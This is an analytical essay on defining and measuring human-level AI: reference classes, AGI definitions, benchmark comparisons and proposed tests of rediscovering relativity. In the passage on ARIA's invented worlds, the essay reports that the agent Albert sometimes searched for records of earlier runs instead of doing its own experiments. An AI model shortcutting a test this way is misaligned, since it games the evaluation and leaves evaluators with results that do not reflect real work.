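Researchers often attribute a person's failure on a test to tiredness or a misunderstood question, but a machine's failure to an inability to reason. Those who object to this distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines, arguing that a difference in performance may come from how researchers gave the test.

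The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for a related mistake, that of judging other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a neural network while ignoring people's grammatical mistakes. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf point out that psychologists apply the distinction between performance and competence in both directions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student may perform badly despite having it. They say researchers almost always consider only the first possibility with language models.

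The strongest reply is that researchers have good reasons to treat models and people differently. A model may have seen a famous puzzle many times in training, so solving it is weaker evidence of reasoning in a model than in a person, especially if the model then fails a disguised version.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) provides evidence for this reply. The researchers tested eight models on probability problems, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average score was 96 per cent on textbook exercises but 59 per cent on problems with tempting wrong answers. The models did almost perfectly on most of the famous puzzles, but their scores fell by more than 20 per cent on average when the researchers disguised the puzzles.

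One disguised puzzle was based on the Monty Hall problem, in which one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. You choose a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and you can then switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. In the disguised version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and you want one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. After you choose a door, the host opens another to reveal a sheep, but it isn't the one you want.

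Suppose you play this game six times and your door hides each prize twice. In the two games where it hides the special sheep, the host shows the ordinary one. In the two where it hides the ordinary sheep, the host shows the special one. In the two where it hides the car, the host shows each sheep once. The host therefore shows the ordinary sheep in three games, and your door hides the special sheep in two of them, so staying gives you the better chance of winning it. Several models gave the answer "switch", which is correct for the original Monty Hall puzzle but not for this version.

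This is good evidence that those models relied partly on memory, but it doesn't show that people reason better, because Avena and colleagues didn't test people, and most people get the original puzzle wrong. Step-by-step reasoning also helped the models considerably, and the best one scored 84 per cent on the problems with tempting answers. The reply is therefore a reason to be suspicious when a model succeeds on a famous puzzle, but not to treat every failure as proof that the model can't reason.

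A fairer rule would count a failure as a slip only if it goes away when an obstacle that isn't part of the ability being tested is removed. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that can't answer in the required format but may still assign the highest probability to the right answer. The same rule should apply to people, whose failures don't always qualify as slips. When Lampinen and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for doing well on Wason's puzzle, those participants did no better than the others.

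## Which people "human level" refers to

A claim that a machine has reached human level needs a reference class, meaning the group of people whose performance counts as "human level". Suppose 100 out of 1,000 adults can read music, and a machine reads it better than 40 of those 100. It also beats the 900 who can't read music at all, so it outperforms 94 per cent of the adults but only 40 per cent of those with the skill. It would be accurate to describe the machine as better than nearly all the adults, or as worse than the typical adult who can read music.

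### From the typical adult to a large organisation

In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do. A lower standard would admit systems that fail at things we expect of almost anyone, while a higher one would require things that many people can't do, even though we think of people as having general intelligence.

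Legg's test has two stages. First, the system attempts thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and it has to match that performance on every one. Then a team with full access to the system's inner workings gets a few months to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If the team finds one, the system fails.

Many people would fail Legg's test, even though he based it on what people can typically do, because hardly anyone is typical at everything. A person who is average in most ways may be dyslexic, bad at recognising faces or unable to follow a map, and a team with months to search would probably find the weakness.

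Legg reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new theories in physics. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, he expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years after that. Two forecasters whose dates differ by several years may therefore disagree only about which people AI must match. In September 2026, CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* reported that he thought it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived and stood by his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

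Hendrycks and colleagues use the standard of a "well-educated adult", which is a little higher than Legg's and also vaguer. A well-educated lawyer and chemist may share little specialist knowledge, so the standard does not specify how much law or chemistry the machine must know.

Many benchmarks compare models with experts instead. Romero and colleagues, writing in early 2026, report that specialists average about 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, while leading models score 85 to 88 per cent. Other comparisons use teams of experts. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, describe a 2025 contest on problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22 per cent of the problems and the average team of mathematicians about 19 per cent. Combined,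 the teams solved about 35 per cent, counting every problem that at least one team solved.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind that Legg co-wrote, replace the single bar with a ladder called "Levels of AGI":

| Level | Performance it requires | A narrow system at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
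| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

To reach a level on the ladder, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. It can still fail some of them, which Legg's test does not allow. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at Level 1 overall, though they thought it was already Competent at writing short essays.

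"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question. A machine's written English, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This rules out easy wins such as outperforming the 900 people who can't read music, but it makes Level 2 much harder to reach than the word "competent" suggests. The machine would have to match the median radiologist at reading X-rays, the median contract lawyer at drafting contracts and the median Finnish speaker at Finnish, and do about as well on most other cognitive tasks. No one has more than a small fraction of these skills, so a Level 2 general system would already have a wider range of skills than any person.

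*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the ladder doesn't specify how to turn percentiles on particular tasks into an overall level. The ladder's creators also work for a company with an interest in how its own systems rank, and they name no outside body to check the rankings.

The most demanding standard is the best person on every task. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used it at Davos in January 2026, in remarks reprinted in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026). He said that AGI must have every human cognitive capability, including those that Einstein used to create general relativity and that Picasso and Mozart used to create new kinds of art. He then added the physical abilities of elite athletes. Marcus shares this definition, and in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* he accuses Legg of moving the goalposts by settling for typical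 performance.

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, an online essay from October 2025, makes the opposite complaint. It points out that a definition like Hassabis's excludes every person who has ever lived, because nobody has world-class abilities in every respect. The standard combines the best abilities of many different people, such as Einstein's in physics and Mozart's in opera.

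Even on ordinary benchmarks, "human level" can refer to a group's combined results rather than a typical person's. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people collectively solved essentially every task in ARC-AGI-2, but only 62 per cent of their 13,405 attempts succeeded. The statement that "humans can solve all the tasks" therefore doesn't mean that a typical participant could.

Hassabis's defence is that all these people had the same kind of brain. If AGI means a design as capable as the human brain's, then anything a human brain has achieved is relevant. But Einstein and Mozart developed their abilities through very different lives, so a fair test of the design would let engineers train one copy for physics and another for music. Hassabis instead asks for one system that can do both.

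A large organisation is the closest real thing to his imaginary person, because it can employ both a physicist and a composer. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) informally describe superintelligence as a system more capable than a large organisation. Beating every individual at a task, as Level 5 requires, may be much easier than beating a thousand people who divide the work and check one another's results.

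### DeepMind's proposed baseline

Burnell and colleagues propose a procedure for comparing machines with people on each of the ten faculties in their taxonomy. Testers would recruit a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to American high school. Everyone would do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to tools. For each faculty, the testers would report the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms.

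Burnell and colleagues want a wide sample to see the full range of human ability. They require schooling because they want to know how a system will cope with real work, which uses knowledge that people usually gain through education and adult life. The reason is sensible, but the requirement excludes a large share of the world's adults, so a system at the median of this sample would probably be above the median of humanity.

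Giving people and AI systems "the same tools" is harder than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test an AI system together with its built-in tools, since companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. But psychologists usually take people's tools away when testing them. If an AI system has a built-in calculator, equal treatment could mean giving people calculators too or banning the system's, and that choice could greatly change the results of an arithmetic test.

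They describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but it isn't true of whole people. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People's scores are in fact correlated, so the share is higher. If they follow the usual bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, it is

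1 / (10 + 1) ≈ 9%

A machine exactly at the median on all ten faculties would beat about 9 per cent of people at everything, lose to another 9 per cent at everything, and do better than the rest on some faculties and worse on others. Few people are average at everything, and calling such a machine "typical" hides this.

At the other extreme, Burnell and colleagues imagine a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They warn that even this system would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. They don't use the best score in the sample as a threshold because its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

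### A scale for all of humanity

Romero and colleagues propose to measure how hard a question is by how few people in the world could answer it. The level of a question is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, each extra level means that a tenth as many people would succeed:

| Who would succeed | L when B = 10 |
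|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 |
| Half of all people | 0.3 |
| One person in ten | 1 |
| One person in a thousand | 3 |
| One person in a million | 6 |
| One person alive, out of about 8.3 billion | 9.9 |

The appeal is that a level would mean the same thing on every test. If a model could reliably answer reasoning questions at level 3 but memory questions only at level 1, we could say its reasoning ability would be rare among people and its memory ordinary.

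Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate p, starting with five sources of human results. Two are international school tests, PISA for 15-year-olds and TIMSS for younger pupils. The third, ICAR, is a set of public reasoning puzzles taken mostly by students, many of them American. The fourth, the UK Biobank, tested British adults, mostly middle-aged, and the fifth covers 189 residents of the United States and Britain.

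A language model then extrapolates to everyone else. For example, one PISA question gives a formula relating the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and asks for his walking speed. About 19 per cent of the students solved it. The researchers give the model the question, that success rate and a description of the students, and ask it to estimate what percentage of people worldwide would solve it, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting and health.

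To check the method, they gave models the success rate of one subgroup, such as older people or a single country, asked them to estimate the rate in the full sample, and compared the estimates with the actual rate. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA and 12 to 16 on TIMSS. Assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup gives an average error of about 7 points on ICAR and 13 on TIMSS. The models therefore improved the estimate considerably on ICAR, but on TIMSS they made little difference or made it worse.

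The TIMSS results also varied greatly by country. In a group that included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation between estimated and true success rates was about 0.59. In a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates had almost no relation to which questions were hard. Most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so this is a serious weakness in a scale for the whole world. The check was also much easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the sample whose result the model had to estimate.

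Romero and colleagues compared their estimates with the difficulty levels in ADeLe, which rates questions on 18 scales. In ADeLe, each extra level was assumed to make success about ten times rarer, but the estimates suggested a factor of about 32 for task length and only 1.7 for quantitative and logical reasoning. Three levels up, success would be about 33,000 times rarer on the first scale and five times on the second. "Level 4" therefore doesn't yet mean the same thing for different abilities, which the new scale is meant to fix.

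There is almost no data for the top of the scale. School tests contain questions that a fair number of pupils can answer, because teachers learn nothing from a question that everyone fails. Even a very large sample would contain few people who could answer the hardest questions. The UK Biobank gave its reasoning test to 168,415 people. If the test had included a question at level 5, which one person in 100,000 can answer, fewer than two of them would be expected to answer it, and probably none would answer one at level 6.

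Guessing makes this worse because about a quarter of people who guess on a question with four options will be right. However hard such a question is, it can't rise above level 0.6 unless a wrong option is especially tempting. The ICAR and UK Biobank questions are all multiple-choice, so levels 6 to 9.9 extrapolate the formula beyond anything these tests could measure.

Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the world's population includes babies and people with dementia, so beating its average may be easier than beating healthy, educated adults. They reply that they use the population only to set the units, as the size of the Earth was once used to set the length of the metre, and that researchers can then place any group of people on the scale. This is a good answer for the lower levels. But metres work for long distances because each one is the same length, and nobody has shown that the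 steps near the top of this scale are equal.

### How the time limit can reverse the ranking

Even with a fixed group of people, whether AI or humans score higher can depend on how much time they have. In November 2024 the evaluation group METR published RE-Bench, which compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven tasks in AI research, such as making a program run faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents used models from 2024, so the result is dated.

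For people, METR's 32-hour score is the best result from four separate eight-hour attempts, mostly by different experts. Part of the human advantage at 32 hours therefore came from having several people to choose from, so the comparison is partly with a group.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later METR study, turned six of these tasks into pass-or-fail tests. The pass mark was the average score of experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. A pass mark based on two hours of work would have been lower, and models would have reached it sooner. The study also notes that the experts could use AI tools, which may have raised the human baseline.

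People may gain more from extra time because they learn as they go. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) lists several ways a person's risk of failure can fall during a long task, including learning within the task, sudden insight, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Boredom and tiredness eventually counteract these effects.

Suppose a machine has a constant 20 per cent chance per hour of making a fatal mistake. A person has a 30 per cent chance in each of the first two hours, but then understands the task and has only a 5 per cent chance in each later hour.

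| Length of task | Machine succeeds | Person succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.8² = 64% | 0.7² = 49% |
| 8 hours | 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% | 0.7² × 0.95⁶ ≈ 36% |

The same machine does better than the same person on the short task and worse on the long one. This example varies the length of the task, while RE-Bench varied the time allowed for the same task. In both cases, learning as they work could help people.

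By October 2026 the pattern on research tasks looked different. In TasteVal, the test of experiment design, experts could use up to 40 hours of computing, but Claude Opus 5.5 typically needed less than half as much as the best expert. This suggests that the model would still have been ahead at limits well beyond eight hours. However, TasteVal used different tasks from RE-Bench and did not count the model's thinking between experiments, and the choice of what to time can affect whether a machine or a person comes out faster.

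### The argument that AI is already at human level

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI had already reached human level (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and compare AI with individual people. Johnson, writing for their university, quotes Eddy Keming Chen's point that no individual knows everything or can solve every problem. Chen argues that it would be unfair to demand this of a machine. The researchers also deny that general intelligence requires a human-like mechanism or abilities beyond those of people.

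They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **The Turing-test tier** requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the real people.
- **The expert tier** requires gold-medal results in olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
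- **The superhuman tier** requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues held that leading models had met the first two tiers. They don't treat the third as a requirement for general intelligence, because few people ever meet it. The proofs of autumn 2026 are much closer to the third tier than anything available in February, though mathematicians still disagree about how new the ideas in them are.

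This argument is strong against Hassabis's definition, because it is hard to see why a machine should need Einstein's achievements to be as intelligent as someone who has none of them. It is weaker against Legg's, because in December 2025 he thought models still lacked abilities that nearly everyone has, such as learning a new job over months or counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. Chen and colleagues can answer that individual people have gaps too. The disagreement is then over how many ordinary failures a generally intelligent system can have, which the phrase "almost all" in their definition doesn't settle.

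Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, found the article's use of its definition inconsistent. The article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but describes critics' claim that it requires a body as an anthropocentric bias. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that people do, a machine that can't do it falls short by the article's own definition. One possible reply is that movement is among the few tasks that "almost all" allows a system to miss. Another is that movement isn't a cognitive task. Both replies are reasonable, but each raises again the problem of deciding which tasks belong on the list.

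Will Conner objected in the same discussion that general intelligence may require forming new goals and pursuing them as circumstances change. Chen and colleagues had compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. Conner thought this argument was too brief, and he has a point, since an oracle that never sets itself a task might be very intelligent without being intelligent in every way that people are. That difference may not matter to an employer who assigns the work, but it probably would to someone choosing a head of research.

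Other critics reject the behavioural evidence itself. Tim Maudlin, for example, argues from the case of a machine that only looks up its answers. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, argues that people and language models can't be compared as black boxes. He says we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do, but we can already explain what language models do, because engineers built them to predict text. In his view, showing that a machine is generally intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

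No machine could ever meet that condition, because everything a machine does is the result of its mechanism. Vannacci says he doesn't think artificial general intelligence is impossible, but his test would rule it out for any machine whose mechanism we know. The test would also wrongly imply that nobody had ever been intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely. Knowing that engineers trained a model to predict text doesn't tell us which problems it can solve, so researchers have to test it.

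The philosopher Edward Feser has a more fundamental objection to the idea of thinking machines. In a 2019 essay, he compared a computer that simulates thought to a conjuror, who isn't doing real magic however good the trick is. In his view, the symbols in a computer mean something only because people give them meaning. If he is right, success at all three tiers would show only a better simulation. But a correct proof is still a proof even if the computer that produced it wasn't thinking, so his objection matters much more to people who want to know whether machines think than to those who fear that machines will outdo them.

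*Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the question itself is the problem. Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing, although the second term has acquired many other meanings. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* describes a proposal in *Science* to stop treating progress as a single path towards human level. The proposal suggests, among other things, asking whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role.

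That approach also gives a way to choose a reference class. A hospital considering an AI system for diagnosis should compare it with the doctors its patients would otherwise see, working with their usual tools and time. The typical adult is too low a standard for this purpose, and the world's best diagnostician is irrelevant if she works elsewhere. For the argument about human advantage, the right class is the people who stand to lose the advantage. That means others who could do the job if the concern is one person's job, and people working together in companies, universities and governments if the concern is humanity's control of its future.

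## The Einstein test: rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis thinks AGI must have the abilities Einstein used to create general relativity. In February 2026 he proposed testing for them by training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it produced the theory, as Einstein did in 1915. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, points out that the machine would have to do every step of the scientific work, from finding a regularity to reviewing its own theory. The proposal also avoids the usual difficulty of marking new ideas, because examiners could check the machine's answer against a known theory that was absent from its training data.

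A slightly earlier paper, *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024), suggests testing rediscovery by asking an AI first to work out from the night sky that the planets go round the Sun, then to find laws of motion inside the video game Minecraft.

### What a machine would know in 1911

By the end of 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. He had used it to predict that the Sun bends passing starlight by an angle of

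2GM / (c²R)

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light and R is how close the light comes to the Sun's centre. For light that grazes the Sun, this is about 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity gives 4GM / (c²R), exactly twice as much, because it also takes account of the curvature of space. Examiners could use this as a quick check, since a machine that merely repeated the 1911 argument would give the smaller angle.

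The cutoff therefore determines which discovery the machine has to make. The table below includes special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time for observers moving at constant speed.

| Last year of training text | What physicists already had | What the machine must find |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Newton's gravity and the theory of electromagnetism | Both theories of relativity |
| 1904 | Also Hendrik Lorentz's equations for moving bodies | Both theories, with much of the mathematics of the first already available |
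| 1906 | Also special relativity | The link between gravity and acceleration, and general relativity |
| 1911 | Also that link, and four-dimensional spacetime | Gravity as curvature, and the equations for it |

Tom Zahavy doubts that a language model could arrive at Einstein's physical assumptions, though he doesn't doubt that it could derive general relativity from them. Hassabis's 1911 cutoff would give the model papers that already contain some of those assumptions, so a 1906 cutoff would test Zahavy's doubt better.

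The language of the training text matters too, because a machine trained only on English would have missed most of what Einstein read. He wrote these papers in German, and a standard account of the mathematics he later needed for curved space was in French.

### A fuller protocol

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld published a more detailed version, which they call the Einstein Test. It works as follows:

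1. The developers give a testing team their system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts then chooses a past breakthrough, which the developers don't know in advance.
3. The committee supplies a dataset of everything people knew before the breakthrough and nothing from after it. The system can train on this data and consult it again during the test, but gets no other outside knowledge.
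4. The testing team describes the unsolved problems of the time, taking care not to hint at which facts will turn out to matter.
5. The system can ask for experiments. Experts supply the results if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them. Otherwise they say that the experiment isn't feasible, and the system can design another approach, which the experts must carry out.
6. The system continues until it announces an answer or gives up. Experts verify the answer formally and compare it with the historical one. To pass, the system must produce a theory that is formally equivalent to the original or better.

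Benrimoh and colleagues don't set limits on time or computing, or say how to choose the experts and the breakthroughs, how to assemble the data, or how exactly to decide whether a system has reproduced a discovery. They also don't say how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce, or what kind. They want historians of science, AI experts and leading figures in each field to settle these matters. They also expect it to be hard to keep later knowledge out of the data.

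Giving neutral guidance may be just as hard. For special relativity, they suggest, for example, asking the machine to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had measured time dilation in 1905, and it is one of the theory's strangest predictions. Telling the machine about it would give away much of the answer.

A machine could also meet the requirement of formal equivalence while missing what physicists most admire in Einstein's theory. Lorentz's equations, after small corrections, make the same predictions as special relativity, but Lorentz assumed an ether, an undetectable medium that carries light. Einstein dropped the ether and derived the equations from two general principles. A machine that corrected Lorentz's equations but kept the ether could still pass a purely formal check.

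### Language models trained on old text

Michael Hla made an early attempt with a language model called Machina Mirabilis. It has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, so it had not read about relativity or quantum theory. When Hla described landmark experiments to it, the model occasionally wrote something close to the later ideas, for example that light comes in definite amounts of energy. He thought it was too small to reason properly.

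Such sentences are weak evidence of discovery. Books from before 1900 discuss Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so a model could come close to the modern idea by recombining old phrases. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) shows why a control is useful. A model with 110 million parameters, trained on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, sometimes wrote that the Earth moves. But it wrote this more often before this training, so it probably didn't infer the idea from the texts.

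In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford present the largest historical language model they knew of at the time, with 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It can't be used for Hassabis's test, because writers in English had been discussing general relativity for more than a decade by 1931, and they don't report testing it on relativity. But it shows how easily later knowledge can leak into such a model.

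Levine and colleagues used software to filter out text that seemed too modern, but an earlier version of the model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The larger version contains information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. This information could have come from misdated documents, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Modern transcription software can also insert recent facts when it transcribes old pages. A single modern footnote could invalidate a test of whether a model can rediscover relativity.

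Modern influence can also enter a historical model through later training. Levine and colleagues taught their model to hold a conversation by having a current Claude model grade its answers. They acknowledge that this gives it some modern habits, and one version wrote in the style of online lists. Examiners could reduce this risk by training a historical model on exercises from old mathematics textbooks, which can be graded using only the printed answers.

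The model has shown a limited ability to go beyond the text it was trained on. Levine and colleagues gave it example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991. One program encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which suggests it had some grasp of undoing an operation. However, all its correct programs were single lines or small edits like this one, whereas Einstein worked on general relativity for eight years.

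If these models fail to find relativity, the small amount of text they were trained on would be enough to explain it. Felin and Holweg estimate that a large model of early 2024 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times as many as Machina Mirabilis and 50 times as many as the 1930 model. The old text is also of lower quality. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as they did from human transcriptions of the same texts. A simple clean-up raised this to 70 per cent. Transcription software does worst on complicated layouts, so pages of equations probably contain more errors than pages of novels.

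Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", a model of the same design that learned from the web. Such a twin would be a good control for the Einstein test. If it also failed at an equally hard problem whose answer it hadn't read, the historical model's failure would be evidence about the limits of small models, not of language models in general.

In April 2026 they estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model would be a large improvement, but still far weaker than the systems that settled famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. There may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a model as strong as those systems with present methods.

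### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Researchers can avoid old books by training a model on observations instead. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million sequences of planets moving round suns. They trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is exact.

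They then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

which states that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance r between them. They gave the model some examples of forces, trained it to predict others and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The formula was nonsense, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. In one sample the force depended on one of the masses and not on distance at all.

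Like the model, Johannes Kepler could predict orbits accurately without knowing about gravity, which Newton explained decades later. But Kepler also wrote down laws that other people could use, which the model did not do.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up their model. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it could hardly work out distances. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The new model fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When the team also restricted it to the planet's most recent positions, it formed an internal representation of Newton's gravitational force.

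So this failure came from one design, not from a general limit on neural networks. But the fix raises a problem for any test of rediscovery. Although Liu and colleagues fairly describe their changes as simple and general, they knew which law they were looking for and could keep adjusting the design until it appeared. Developers who enter the Einstein test will also know about relativity. Keeping the choice of breakthrough secret reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because there are a limited number of famous breakthroughs to prepare for.

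### Invented universes

Testers can use today's strongest models if nobody has written about the laws to be discovered. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funder ARIA, describes five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. A system called Albert explores each world with three to six simulated instruments. It uses a language model in several roles, including proposing hypotheses, choosing which to test and running the experiments. It has up to 24 hours to submit its theory.

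The results varied greatly by world. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found all the rules in a world about cause and effect, where GPT-5.5 missed one. In the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, neither found more than three of the five, and these worlds had some rules that no model found. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

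ARIA scored models generously, counting each one's best run out of three in each world and not penalising wrong rules. If a model has an even chance of finding each of five rules, it finds an average of 2.5 in a single run but about 3.4 in the best of three. A model that proposed ten rules, three of them correct, would score the same as one that proposed only those three, though someone would still have to find out which three were correct.

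ARIA found that leakage can happen even in an invented world. In early runs, Albert sometimes looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing its own experiments, so ARIA had to isolate each run. ARIA has also kept the details of the worlds secret so they don't end up in future training data.

Zhang tested whether models can set aside the physics they know by giving them worlds with different laws. In one, force equals mass times velocity, so an object moves only while something pushes it. Another follows Aristotle's physics, and a third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas. The model reads about 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, works out rules, makes them precise and uses them to predict new cases. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a combined 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World.

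In Decay World, the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often calculated the wrong amount because they reverted to ordinary physics. Einstein faced a similar difficulty, since he had to give up parts of the Newtonian physics he had learned as a student. When the models reviewed their work, they reported no mistakes in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

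A larger test separates memory from discovery more precisely. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (September 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues took 118 problems from current research and altered a published formula in each, for example by adding a term to a law about how the ground shakes in an earthquake. The model chose which measurements to make in a simulation and tried to recover the altered law.

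Memory helped the models recover the published part of each law, but not the full altered law. Averaged over 14 models, recovery of the published form fell from 92 per cent for formulas that every model could recite to 61 per cent for those that none could. Recovery of the full altered law was about 12 or 13 per cent in both cases. GPT-6 did far better, recovering 42 per cent of the full laws, and 39 per cent of those whose published form no model could recite. This is good evidence that it can find structure it hasn't read about. The task is still a long way from the Einstein test, because Huang and colleagues told the models which variables mattered and started from laws that people had already found.

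### Disguised discoveries and recent ones

A test that is easier to run uses a real discovery but hides its name. A 2025 workshop abstract for *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, proposed turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without technical terms. The full study, also from 2025, instead uses 1,214 papers from a machine-learning conference. One model rewrites each paper's abstract as a problem with no hint of the solution, and another tries to solve it from memory, revising its proposal after criticism. The papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read them.

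The models solved more than 70 per cent of the problems but matched the published solution less than 19 per cent of the time. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were solving problems rather than reciting answers. That is plausible, but "solved" means that a language model judged the plan feasible and complete. Twenty human experts reviewing a smaller set of newer problems also tended to prefer the models' plans. But they were judging whether a plan would probably work, while the original researchers had to carry theirs out successfully.

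The low rate of rediscovery matters for the Einstein test because a problem may have several good solutions. A machine might find one that scientists didn't, and the examiners would have to judge it without a reference solution. Mishra and colleagues also found that the models failed when a solution required transferring an idea from one field to another. Einstein made this kind of transfer when he used the geometry of curved surfaces to describe gravity.

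Removing names doesn't always hide a discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a small open-weight model pairs of theories and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. The model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time with the original names, but only 48 per cent, about the same as guessing, when the names were replaced. But it still got every relativity trial right, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Relativity may therefore be one of the worst choices for a test that relies on disguising the theory.

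Researchers can also test models on discoveries made after the models were trained. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, using chemical formulas for new materials and changes to DNA sequences. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. If a birdwatcher has seen many species just once, there are probably many more she hasn't seen. Similarly, a model trained on data with many facts that appear only once gives more weight to possibilities outside that data.

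Many of those possibilities are false. If γ is the share of a model's plausible new suggestions that turn out to be true, then

discoveries / false suggestions = γ / (1 − γ)

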